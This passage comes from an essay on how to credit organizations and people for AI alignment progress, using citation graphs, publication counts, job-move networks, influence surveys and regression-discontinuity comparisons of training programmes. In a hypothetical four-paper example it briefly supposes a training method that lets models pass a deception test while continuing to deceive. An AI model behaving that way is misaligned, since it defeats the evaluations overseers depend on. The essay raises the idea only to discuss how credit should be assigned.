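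Shen and Barabási's method also has the drawback of needing later citations. *Quantifying hierarchy in scientific teams* (2022) compared it with a model that predicts who led a paper using only information available at publication. On 30 of the Nobel papers, the two measures correlated at 0.579. The model identified 31 of 39 laureates, and Shen and Barabási's method identified 33. A measure that is nearly as accurate and doesn't require a ten-year wait would be more useful for a new alignment paper.

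### Passing credit backwards

Both methods credit only a single paper's authors. To credit earlier work as well, an evaluator can assign part of each paper's credit to the paper itself and the rest to the papers it cites. The evaluator repeats this for the cited papers until the credit reaches papers with no references in the citation graph.

Consider four papers:

- P1, from a university, presents a theory of how models might learn to deceive.
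- P2, from a non-profit, turns the theory into a test, and cites P1.
- P3, from a second university, improves the test, and cites P1 and P2.
- P4, from a company, describes a training method that passes the test, and cites P2 and P3.

Suppose P4 is worth 32 units, and every paper keeps half of what it receives and divides the other half equally among its references. P4 keeps 16 and passes 8 each to P2 and P3. P3 keeps 4 and passes 2 each to P1 and P2. P2 now has 8 + 2 = 10, so it keeps 5 and passes 5 to P1. P1 has no references in the graph, so it keeps everything it receives, 2 + 5 = 7. The four shares add up to 32.

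| Assumption | P1, first university | P2, non-profit | P3, second university | P4, company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each paper keeps a half | 7 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| Each paper keeps a quarter | 16.9 | 4.1 | 3 | 8 |
| Each keeps a half, but P4 does not cite P2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The fraction of credit that each paper keeps is a guess, but it determines whether the company or the first university gets the most credit. One missing reference reduces the non-profit's credit by 60% and doubles the second university's, even though the history of the research is the same.

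Because researchers cite what they used, this procedure credits only the approach they took. Doron-Arad and Mossel give the example of an infinite sum that Euler worked out in 1735 using identities due to Newton. Someone later found a simple geometric proof that uses Pythagoras's theorem. A citation graph of Euler's work would lead to Newton but not to Pythagoras. A contribution analysis would give the same result, whereas Shapley values can also credit an alternative that nobody used. Unlike the time-ordered Shapley value, however, the graph gives some credit to early theory that became useful only when somebody built on it.

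Dividing credit equally among references is harder to defend. A researcher may cite one paper for the central idea and another for a routine statistic, and as Doron-Arad and Mossel note, citations acknowledge earlier work without weighting it.

Deep Funding is an attempt to supply such weights for open-source software. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, helped launch it in late 2024 to share money among the programs Ethereum depends on. Its graph links each program to the software it uses. The graph has far too many links for people to judge individually, so contestants propose weights for all of them, usually with help from AI models. Human jurors then answer a small sample of simpler questions, such as which of two software libraries contributed more to a program, and by how much. The proposals that best match the jurors' answers determine how the money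 is shared.

Say a juror thinks one library was worth four times as much as another. A proposal that gives them 30% and 10% implies a ratio of three, and one that gives them 20% each implies a ratio of one. A natural measure of error is the squared difference between the logarithms of the juror's ratio and the proposal's. This is (ln 4 − ln 3)² = 0.08 for the first proposal and (ln 4 − ln 1)² = 1.92 for the second, so the first would have much more influence on the result.

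Reviewers could do the same for alignment papers. If they judged that P2 mattered three times as much to P4 as P3 did, P4 would pass on 12 and 4 units instead of 8 and 8, and the non-profit would end up with 6.5 units instead of 5. Comparing two papers is probably much easier than imagining the field without one of them, but reviewers would still have to judge how much of each paper was original. Software also has a practical advantage, because a program usually won't run if its developers leave out a library it needs, whereas a paper reads just as well without a reference to the work that inspired it.

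### Counting alignment papers

The AI Safety Research Tracker (2026) is the largest count of safety papers by organization. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four categories: AI safety, meaning misalignment and risks from the most advanced models; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

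The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, assigned each to one of 17 subfields, and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of the total) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even without that year's NeurIPS papers. Three quarters of the safety papers date from 2025 or 2026, so they have had little time to gather the later citations that some methods rely on.

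To link papers to organizations, the tracker's creators searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organizations, training programmes and funders. A language model classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and picked the organization that had apparently led the work. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available text had a confirmed link to a listed name.

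The ranking depends on the counting rule:

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization that led the paper | MATS, 48 | Mila, 46 | Google DeepMind, 42 |
| Any author's affiliation | Google DeepMind, 107 | OpenAI, 74 | Anthropic, 51 |

Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers but led only 42 of them. The people who compiled these figures attribute the gap to how often company researchers co-author or mentor work that others lead.

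The first rule is not quite even-handed, though neither rule is wrong. A company gets credit for a paper only if its own researchers led it, while a training programme such as MATS can get credit when the authors only thank it in the acknowledgements. The creators also admit that they were more lenient with non-commercial organizations, so Mila sometimes got credit for papers its members had only co-authored or mentored. They estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. That could be about five papers for each of the top three, more than the gap between any two neighbours in the first row.

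Fractional counting would be a compromise. Google DeepMind would get some credit for each of the 107 papers, but full credit only for those its staff wrote alone.

In their acknowledgements, authors credited Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. These counts show how widely Open Philanthropy's money has spread through the conference literature, but not how much each paper received or whether the research would have happened anyway. A foundation that pays for a training programme may also get no mention if the participants thank only the programme.

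Safety organizations are publishing more papers but account for a smaller share of the field. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were connected to a listed organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text were, or 16%. Nine papers are too few for a reliable baseline, but most of the recent growth clearly comes from people outside the listed organizations.

Safety organizations may have caused some of the growth by defining problems that outsiders then took up, so their falling share doesn't show that they matter less than they used to. If they did cause some of it, the outsiders' papers should cite theirs, and the creators suggest analysing citations between the two groups as future work. Until someone does, we can't tell from the falling share whether safety organizations inspired the newcomers or the newcomers arrived by themselves.

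The creators also caution that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy. They had only part of the text of the 2026 ICML papers, partly because 45 had changed their titles. They did not score how much a paper reduces the largest risks, because they found that language models judge this poorly and that people sometimes disagree about it.

### Communities that do not cite each other

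The tracker classifies ethics and fairness separately from safety, so a group that studies biased or unaccountable AI gets no credit, however much it contributes. Many of these researchers would say they are working on alignment too. Citations could give them at least some credit if the two communities regularly built on each other's work, but the evidence suggests that they don't do this often.

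In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers from the same community. More than 85% of the connections between the two communities came from 5% of the papers. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one community rose to 90.7%.

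The two groups are less separate than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers using two lists of keywords, and 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both. They studied co-authorship and deliberately avoided citations, which they consider a noisy sign of influence. Their results show that the two groups rarely work together, which is only indirect evidence about citation bias.

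Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) came closer to the question in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers, and had a language model judge how far each one engaged with the other side's positions and combined ideas from both. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 59 papers as seriously trying to bridge the divide. These figures aren't citation rates either, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that such separation can lead one community to rediscover what the other already knows without citing it.

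Suppose an ethics group publishes a method for explaining a model's decisions, and two years later a safety group publishes an equivalent one, apparently independently. A company's alignment team, which reads mainly safety papers, adopts the method and cites the safety group. The ethics group gets no credit in a citation graph. That may be fair if the question is whose paper the company used, but it is unfair if the safety group got the idea indirectly from the ethics group, which the graph would not show.

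Shen and Barabási's method has a similar bias. An author whose other work comes from the readers' community will get more joint citations than a co-author from outside it, even if the two contributed equally.

Citation counts also depend on the size of the research community. The tracker found 657 papers on interpretability but only 9 on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. A control paper that all the others cited would have 8 citations from within its subfield, while an interpretability paper would have 13 if just 2% of the others cited it. Evaluators can correct for this by comparing papers within the same subfield, provided they can agree on where the subfields begin and end.

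### What the papers leave out

Conferences are a poor record of the field because much of its work appears elsewhere. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and new results often appear first as preprints and blog posts. They had to add material from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers to get a reasonable sample. The tracker's creators also consider unpublished and informally published work a large part of the field. The count of only nine control papers probably reflects this, and an organization that specialized in control would barely appear in the rankings.

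Companies also don't publish some of their most consequential safety work. The tests that led OpenAI to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra affected what the public could use, but they will appear in a citation graph only if someone writes them up and other researchers cite the write-up. Advice is even harder to trace. The best evidence of METR's part in the first frontier safety policy is a thank-you in the policy itself, which no database of papers includes.

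A citation does not show whether a paper's influence was good. Researchers cite papers to criticize them, and a team that uses an alignment method to make a more powerful model will cite the method just as a safety team would. In the graph of four papers, P4's method might train models to pass the test for deception while continuing to deceive. An evaluator could then value P4 at −32 units, and the same arithmetic would assign −7 to P1 and −5 to P2. But someone has to read P4 to learn that its value is negative, and to decide whether the people who wrote the theory should be held responsible for what a company later did with it.

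The most successful ideas may stop being cited because everybody knows them, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation." Hindsight's teams saw this in weapons research, where engineers had relied on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which they had learned as students. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that education was one of the main ways undirected research had proved useful. It also found that people who applied new knowledge mostly learned of it through personal contact. When an alignment researcher joins an AI company and brings an idea that changes how a team tests its models, there may be no paper to cite.

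## Tracing people: job moves and surveys of influence

Researchers carry ideas that never appear in papers, so an evaluator can also try to track the researchers. Employment records show who moved between organizations, and when. The evaluator can fill in some of what the records lack by surveying people about what brought them into the field and what helped or hindered them afterwards.

### Building a talent-flow network

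A talent-flow network is a map of job moves. Each employer is a point, and an arrow from one employer to another shows how many people made that move in a given year. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, built such networks for AI workers from a database of about 535 million employment records in 58 countries. They studied moves between 2010 and 2022 in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, in four steps:

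1. Classify the jobs. The researchers compared each job title and description with a list of 213 AI terms, and a single match made it an AI job.
2. Link successive employers. If someone's next job was at a different firm, they recorded a move, dated by the start of the new job. It counted as an AI move if the job the person left was an AI job.
3. Weight the links by the number of people who made each move that year.
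4. Compute centrality. They used PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, which gives a firm a high score if it hires from firms that have high scores themselves.

The PageRank of firm i is

PR(i) = 0.15 / n + 0.85 × Σⱼ PR(j) × wⱼᵢ / sⱼ

Here n is the number of firms, wⱼᵢ is the number of people who moved from firm j to firm i, and sⱼ is the number who left firm j for any firm in the network.

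Suppose that in one year four people leave a university, two for a non-profit and two for a company. Four people leave the non-profit for the company, and one leaves the company for the university. The company then scores 0.40, the university 0.39 and the non-profit 0.21. The university hired one person and the non-profit hired two, but the university scores almost twice as high because its recruit was the only person to leave the company, so the formula passes 85% of the company's score to the university. In alignment, where the average technical organization has about nine people, one job move could change the ranking.

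Li and colleagues found that AI workers were increasingly going to the same few firms. Among firms that hired anyone from an AI job, the top tenth hired 73.0% of these workers in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010. For other workers, the top tenth's share stayed near 83%, so AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring. In the United States, a firm that had already hired ten times as many AI workers as another could expect to hire about eleven times as many new ones.

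Even so, the leading firms changed fairly often. On average, 72.6% of the most central tenth of American firms in the AI network were still in that group a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network of other workers.

More central firms also tend to be worth more. When a firm's PageRank rose by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, its enterprise value (roughly, the price of buying the whole firm) was about 2.3% higher the following year, after adjusting for its workforce, assets and cash. Firms that jumped up the ranking were later worth around 10% more than similar firms that had not. The recruits may have brought useful knowledge, but Li and colleagues also allow that a firm with good prospects may attract both workers and investors, in which case the recruits need not have caused the rise in value.

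Company value is a poor measure of alignment, and this network leaves out most of the alignment field. It covers only companies listed on a stock exchange, which in 2022 excluded OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the universities, non-profits and government institutes. It counts a parent company and its subsidiaries as one firm, so a move between Google DeepMind and another part of Google is not recorded. Moves are classified by the job a person leaves, so a physicist who leaves an engineering firm to work on alignment is counted in the network of non-AI moves, even though newcomers like this are the people training programmes most want credit for.

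An evaluator could build a better network for alignment from staff pages and personal websites, but job titles might not show who works on alignment. One respondent quoted in the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* was about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", to work on models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the results. Someone who makes Anthropic's models faster or cheaper might have the same title.

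### Moves between AI companies

More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a commercial data firm in the UK. In August 2026 it compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, and shared its analysis exclusively with Fortune. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

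These ratios depend heavily on how fast each company is growing, not only on how well it keeps its staff. According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering workforce has grown by about 152% a year, and DeepMind's by 27%. If two companies each start with 100 people and lose ten in a year, the one that grows by 152% has to hire 162 people, a ratio of about 16 to 1. The one that grows by 27% has to hire only 37, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. The first company's ratio is about four times higher, even though both kept the same share of their staff.

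Percentages can mislead too. Zeki found that DeepMind had a net loss in language models and related systems, because 19.2% of the people who left specialized in them, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. But if DeepMind hired two people for every one who left throughout that year, it gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost, so their number rose even as they became a smaller proportion of its staff.

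Nolan's list of specialities includes computer vision and robotics but not alignment, so the quarter of DeepMind's leavers who chose Anthropic could be mainly safety researchers or mainly people who make models more capable. Counting every move to Anthropic as a gain for alignment would mean including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins and joined Anthropic in June 2026.

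### What travels with a person

Even a complete record of job moves would not show what knowledge people took with them, as the founding of Anthropic illustrates. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) map the careers of about 60 people across some 40 organizations, and treat the founders' move from OpenAI to start Anthropic as the most important. The founders included Chris Olah, who works on interpretability, and Jared Kaplan, who had worked out how a model's performance improves with its size, data and computing power. Fletcher and Khan credit the new company with serious safety research, but also argue that it intensified the race its founders had partly hoped to moderate.

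A talent-flow network shows all of this as a single arrow from OpenAI to Anthropic. Separate arrows for safety researchers and everyone else would help a little. But Kaplan's work matters to both groups, because the equations that help a company plan a stronger model can also help a safety team predict what that model will be able to do.

It is also hard to tell whether a move helps the field or only one employer. Jan Leike, who co-led a large alignment team at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic. His move didn't change the number of alignment researchers in the field. Suppose a researcher in this position would have produced 5 units of progress at the old company and produces 8 at the new one. The field gains 3 units, or more if the old company finds a good successor who would otherwise have done something less useful. But the field may lose if the researcher was the only person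 the old company's managers listened to.

When a researcher changes jobs, headcount moves from one organization to another, but knowledge can end up at both. The researcher takes ideas along, while the old team keeps the code and whatever colleagues have learned. Researchers also sometimes come back. Three who had left OpenAI for a new company, Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, possibly with ideas they had picked up at Thinking Machines.

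Fletcher and Khan are more pessimistic. They observe that safety-minded researchers have tended to leave OpenAI, often for Anthropic, and conclude that their discoveries will have little direct effect on OpenAI's models. That conclusion seems too strong for research that Anthropic publishes, although it may well be true of the practical know-how needed to run a safety test. Their map also mostly covers leaders and founders, so it is weak evidence about where ordinary alignment researchers go.

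Li and colleagues suggest checking whether workers brought knowledge with them by linking their earlier experience to their new firm's later patents and products. In alignment, an evaluator could check whether a company changed its safety tests soon after hiring someone from a testing non-profit, and whether companies that made no such hire changed theirs at the same time. If the new tests reused the non-profit's code, that would be much stronger evidence than the job move.

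### Asking people what influenced them

Employment records also don't show why somebody took a job. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation thanked in many safety papers, tried to find out by surveying people whose careers it expected to do a lot of good. It invited 242 people and received 217 replies, even though the form probably took about three hours.

Some respondents worked on problems other than alignment, such as preventing pandemics or building up effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, estimates that most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018, so the results describe a past period.

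The survey began with open questions. Respondents brainstormed about what had increased their positive impact on the world, then chose the four most important factors. About 62% of their 867 answers named neither a specific person nor anything on Open Philanthropy's own list of influences. Some of these were as broad as an altruistic mindset or a supportive family.

Anyone crediting organizations would also have to give individuals much of the credit. Among the answers that named a specific person, organization, piece of writing or discussion group, roughly 40% named organizations and 30% named people the respondents had dealt with directly. Rose reports that, by this measure, some individuals had as much influence through advice and introductions as whole organizations.

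The respondents saw the list of 34 influences only after these open questions. They could answer that an influence had slightly hindered their positive impact, hindered it, or hindered it a lot, which scored −1, −3 and −10. The matching answers for help scored +1, +3 and +10. Each person could use −10 at most three times, and the same limit applied to +10. Respondents could also answer that they had a significant interaction with an influence but its effect was neutral, or that they had no significant interaction with it.

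Keeping those last two answers separate was a good decision, because someone who attended five workshops and got nothing out of them gives an evaluator evidence about the workshops that someone who never attended one can't. But neither answer changes an influence's total score, so the distinction is lost when the points are added up.

People could also tick more than one rating for the same influence. If a respondent chose both "slightly hindered" and "helped", Open Philanthropy averaged the scores:

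(−1 + 3) / 2 = +1

A person who ticked only "slightly helped" would also contribute +1, so the average hides the harm. The average also differs from the net effect, which is +2 for a harm of 1 and a benefit of 3. A person who ticked both "hindered a lot" and "helped a lot" would contribute zero, the same as someone who had never heard of the organization.

Averaging makes sense if a respondent was hesitating between two ratings of a single effect. But two ticks on a form can also mean that the respondent saw both a benefit and a harm. An evaluator who wants to separate benefits from harms should ask for a rating of each and report the two totals side by side.

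### Few harms, and rankings that moved

Respondents rarely reported harm, even though the instructions invited criticism based on a gut feeling. Negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few of the 34 influences, and Open Philanthropy concluded that ignoring them would hardly have changed the ranking. But the survey wasn't anonymous to Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the organizations on the list and may well have been funding some of the respondents.

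Respondents were also more willing to say they disliked an organization than to say it had harmed their work. A separate question asked how they felt about each influence. For one of the 34, which Open Philanthropy did not name, only 17% of the non-neutral responses were positive after weighting.

Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scorers on each measure. It worried that a low score would damage an organization's reputation more than the evidence justified, partly because a programme that was most active before or after the period covered would score low for that reason alone. This concern is reasonable, but the unpublished scores would have been the most useful ones to an outsider trying to identify organizations that had done nothing or caused harm. Open Philanthropy offered to discuss them only with people who got in touch and explained why they needed them.

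The rankings it did publish depend on how it asked the question. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from or rated the list of influences, but 13th or 15th when they answered in their own words. Local effective altruism groups came first or tied for first in the open answers, but fourth or seventh with the list. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves: they named an organization, book or group from the list as one of their four most important factors, then chose a different one over it when picking their top three from the list.

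A list can remind people of something they had forgotten, which should make their answers more accurate. It can also lead them to answer an easier question, such as whether they like the organization. Open Philanthropy could not tell which effect was larger and recommended giving about equal weight to its four ways of measuring influence. It also advised readers to more or less ignore its own position.

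The results also depended on how Open Philanthropy weighted respondents. A small group of advisers guessed how much good each respondent's career would do, and Open Philanthropy counted the more promising people more heavily. Most respondents had weights below 100, and a few had much larger ones. OpenAI ranked much higher with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to have large weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. The survey took place just before some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, and some of them might have answered differently a year later.

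Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that 60% of the 329 respondents, who were not shown a list, named at least one programme or organization that the foundation's capacity-building team was funding among their top four influences. University groups were mentioned most often, 82 times. The essay is by Asya, who works on that team, and it urges people to go into the same kind of work. The figures are still decent evidence that these programmes affect careers, but a respondent who named a programme may also have named three other influences, and the survey doesn't show how much the programme added to those.

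Only six of the 329 named MATS, which had started in the winter of 2021–22. Open Philanthropy had estimated from its first survey that people often took two to four years to go from first hearing about these ideas to the kind of involvement that got them invited. A new programme will therefore get few mentions in a survey like this, however good it is.

Asya also collected some career stories, including that of the founder of Apollo Research. Someone handed the founder a copy of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in the first week of university in 2015. The founder then received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023, and went on to start Apollo. Apollo might not exist if any one of the book, the grant or MATS had been missing. If all three were necessary, and the founder was too, each of the four would have a Shapley value equal to a quarter of what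 Apollo has achieved.

### Where former participants end up

Training programmes often measure their success by the share of former participants who now work in the field. MATS puts this at about 80%. The best-documented source for such claims is the survey in the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, in which 78% of respondents said they were working on alignment, including 29% who were doing so independently.

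But only 72 people replied, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. That implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 (78% of those who replied) said they were working on alignment and 85 didn't reply. If none of those 85 were working on it, the true share would be 36%. If all of them were, it would be 90%. People who have left the field are probably less willing to answer a survey about it, so the true share is more likely below 78% than above it.

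The share working on capabilities, meaning on making AI more powerful, is even less certain. MATS first reported 7%, then corrected it to 1.4% after excluding people outside the scope of the report or its original data. Adding back two alumni who had answered late would raise it to 4.1%, though MATS argued that this would be misleading because several other alumni had also answered late. The category is also loose. Of the three alumni who chose it, one described the job as working on both alignment and pretraining (the stage at which a model acquires most of its general abilities) at Anthropic, another was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and the third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve safety.

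MATS also asked alumni whether it had negatively affected any of the outcomes they reported. Many said no. One had slightly damaged a relationship with a PhD supervisor by leaving for a while to do unrelated work, and another would probably have become a better engineer by staying in an existing job. A third felt out of place in the safety community afterward and became less involved in it. One respondent would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure this was good. These answers are more informative than a score of −1, because an evaluator can see what went wrong and judge how much it matters to the field.

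The 2025 MATS survey had 123 respondents, and *Where do MATS alumni go* covers the 106 whose most recent programme was the fourth or later. It describes the results as an upper bound, since the most successful and engaged alumni are the most likely to reply. Missing answers count as "no", which lowers the figures, though probably by less than the uneven response raises them.

Some of the survey's results are hard to reconcile. Added up across cohorts, the main table puts 95% of respondents at AI safety organizations and 81% at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. Both figures can be right only if most of the labs also count as safety organizations or if respondents could give several answers. The written summary puts the first figure at 50–80% or more. By contrast, in a late-2024 follow-up of scholars in an extension programme, MATS found no clear case of someone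 who had planned to join a frontier lab and done so. An evaluator would need to check the individual answers before using the table to work out where alumni are employed.

The summary also concludes that alumni mainly credited MATS with connections and a stronger résumé, and named skills less often. But its own table lists improved skills first, with 32 mentions, ahead of résumés with 30 and connections with 24. The distinction matters for working out what the programme contributed, because new skills add to what the field can do, whereas a better résumé may only help one applicant beat another.

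A third source, Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, uses online profiles instead of surveys. Clay collected 647 profiles of people who had taken part in nine programmes, including MATS, and estimated that around 80% still worked in AI safety. Clay had no formal definition of safety work, judged the profiles quickly with some help from AI tools, and called the result directional. In reply to a question, Clay also estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

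Using profiles doesn't depend on people replying, but it still misses some of them. Clay could include only alumni who had mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and thought these were perhaps a third to a half of the total. Someone who has moved into banking, for example, has little reason to keep an AI safety fellowship on their profile.

The profiles do show that 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had been through at least one other fellowship, which each programme's own survey would miss. If one of them now works on alignment, two or more programmes can report the same person as a success. Adding up the programmes' figures would overstate how many people they had brought into the field, even if every figure were correct.

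*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, also urges caution about the 80% estimates. It suggests that short or remote programmes probably do worse. More importantly, it points out that when a programme accepts people who aren't already committed to safety, fewer of them may stay, but the programme has more chance of changing what they do.

Suppose 80% of one programme's alumni work in the field, but 75% of its alumni would have done so anyway. At another programme, the figures are 40% and 10%. For every 100 participants, the first adds five people to the field and the second adds thirty. A funder who compared only the shares of alumni in the field would choose the first. Evaluators can ask people in surveys what they would have done otherwise, but as with the placements discussed earlier, they would also have to know whom the employers would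 have hired instead.

### The people nobody asks

The most serious problem with all of these sources is survivor bias, the error of studying only those who made it through. Rose acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's survey mainly collected data about success stories. People who found the field unwelcoming and left would not have been invited to take it. Those who were only partly put off might have been, so the survey could detect mild harms much better than severe ones.

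Suppose a programme has 100 participants. Because of it, 30 go into alignment who would not have done so otherwise, and 20 who would have gone into alignment decide against it. Another 25 go into alignment regardless, and the remaining 25 were never going to. The programme has added a net ten people to the field. But if an evaluator surveys the 55 now working in it, 30 will say the programme helped, 25 will say it made no difference, and the 20 who were driven away will not be counted.

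If the programme had driven away 30 people instead of 20, its net effect on the size of the field would have been zero. A survey of those still working in alignment would still have found 30 people who credited the programme with their careers. Open Philanthropy heard from about 90% of the people it approached, but a high response rate doesn't solve this problem, because the people driven away aren't among those invited.

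The obvious remedy is to list people before any of them leave. A programme could ask all applicants for permission to contact them later, record what they plan to do if rejected, and follow up with all of them two years later, wherever they are working. People who have left the field may not want to spend three hours on a questionnaire, so the programme might get more replies by asking them only what they do now and whether anything it did put them off.

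## Comparison groups and natural experiments

The applicants a training programme turned down are a good comparison group for measuring what the programme changed. They also wanted to enter the field and filled in the same forms, and an evaluator can look up what they are doing now.

The 2026 audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp, found that none had published such a comparison, and none had decided how to measure success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one published a full cost per outcome. Yet according to the audit, all 17 score their applicants numerically, reject most of them and keep their contact details.

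Some figures that programmes advertise are nearly unusable. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, states that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* traced the careers of 101 participants before and after the camp by looking them up, so the results did not depend on who answered a survey. It then estimated which of the people who had become more involved in safety research would have done so anyway. The camp attracts people who are already interested, so without a comparison group there was little basis for that estimate.

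Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that AI Safety Camp had commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to. That is probably right, but it means that programmes with more money face less pressure to show that they work.

The audit prompted at least one disclosure. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses and was not among the 17, published an impact assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding. The assessment includes a response rate, an estimate for people who did not reply, a full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. It has no comparison group, though ML4Good intends to include one for its next cohort. Kidd said MATS was working on an updated impact analysis.

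### The jump at the cutoff

Comparing everyone who got in with everyone who didn't would flatter a programme, because it picks the applicants who were most likely to succeed anyway. Regression discontinuity is a way round this. It uses only the people close to the line, and works in four steps:

1. Every applicant gets a score before anyone decides who gets in.
2. The programme takes everyone at or above a cutoff and nobody below it.
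3. Some time later, the evaluator measures the same outcome for both groups. The audit proposes the share who work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
4. The evaluator fits a line or curve relating the score to the outcome on each side of the cutoff, and measures the gap between the two where they meet it.

Suppose a programme accepts applicants who score 70 or more. The share who later work in the field rises steadily from 20% among those who scored 60 to 30% among those just below 70. Just above 70 it is 42%. Higher scorers do better on both sides of the cutoff, but only getting a place can explain the sudden rise of 12 percentage points at 70.

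This conclusion depends on applicants just above and just below the cutoff being alike in everything except the offer of a place. That assumption fails if staff raise the scores of people they like to get them over the cutoff. An evaluator can look for signs of this, such as unusually many applicants scoring exactly 70, or a jump at the cutoff in something the programme can't have affected, like the number of papers applicants had published before applying.

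### A grant for young Dutch scientists

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this method on a competition much like a selective fellowship. Researchers in the Netherlands who have recently finished a PhD can apply for a grant of €250,000. Committees rank the applicants, and everyone above the funding line gets a grant. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked applicants who missed out.

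| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in later research funding, not counting the first grant. To check whether ability explained the gap, Bol and colleagues compared other neighbouring ranks, such as applicants third and fourth above the funding line with those first and second above it. None of those pairs differed significantly in their chances of winning a mid-career grant.

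Part of the effect came from people giving up. If the narrow winners who applied for a mid-career grant had succeeded only as often as the near-misses who applied, about 15% of the winners would have got one, instead of 26%.

Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff, so the grant advanced people's careers without any measurable gain in their research. This is their most important result for alignment, because an evaluator who measured only jobs could mistake a fellowship for a success when it had moved people into new jobs without improving their research.

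The effect may also be smaller elsewhere. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) repeated the analysis with data from 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, and reported in *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* that the advantage holds across multiple funders and countries. Among all applicants, 26% of those who had won early funding later won further funding, against 15% of those who had not. Close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap therefore reflected existing differences between the winners and the other applicants, and the remaining two points could be partly chance. A talent programme that compared its alumni with all its rejected applicants could easily overstate its effect by as much.

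### Applying it to MATS

MATS is the obvious place to try this because it has described its selection process in detail. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened them, then scored those who passed. *Where do MATS alumni go* explains that for applicants to the largely experimental track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The roughly 600 applicants with the highest scores could then apply to "streams", each run by one or more mentors. The streams ranked their applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

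The cutoff near 600th place looks like the natural one to use, but passing it gave people only a chance of an offer. Evaluators call this a "fuzzy" design, and correct for it by dividing one jump by another:

effect of a place = jump in the outcome / jump in the share who got a place

If passing the cutoff raised the chance of a place from 0% to 20%, and the share later working in the field rose by 4 percentage points, the effect of a place would be 4 / 0.20 = 20 percentage points.

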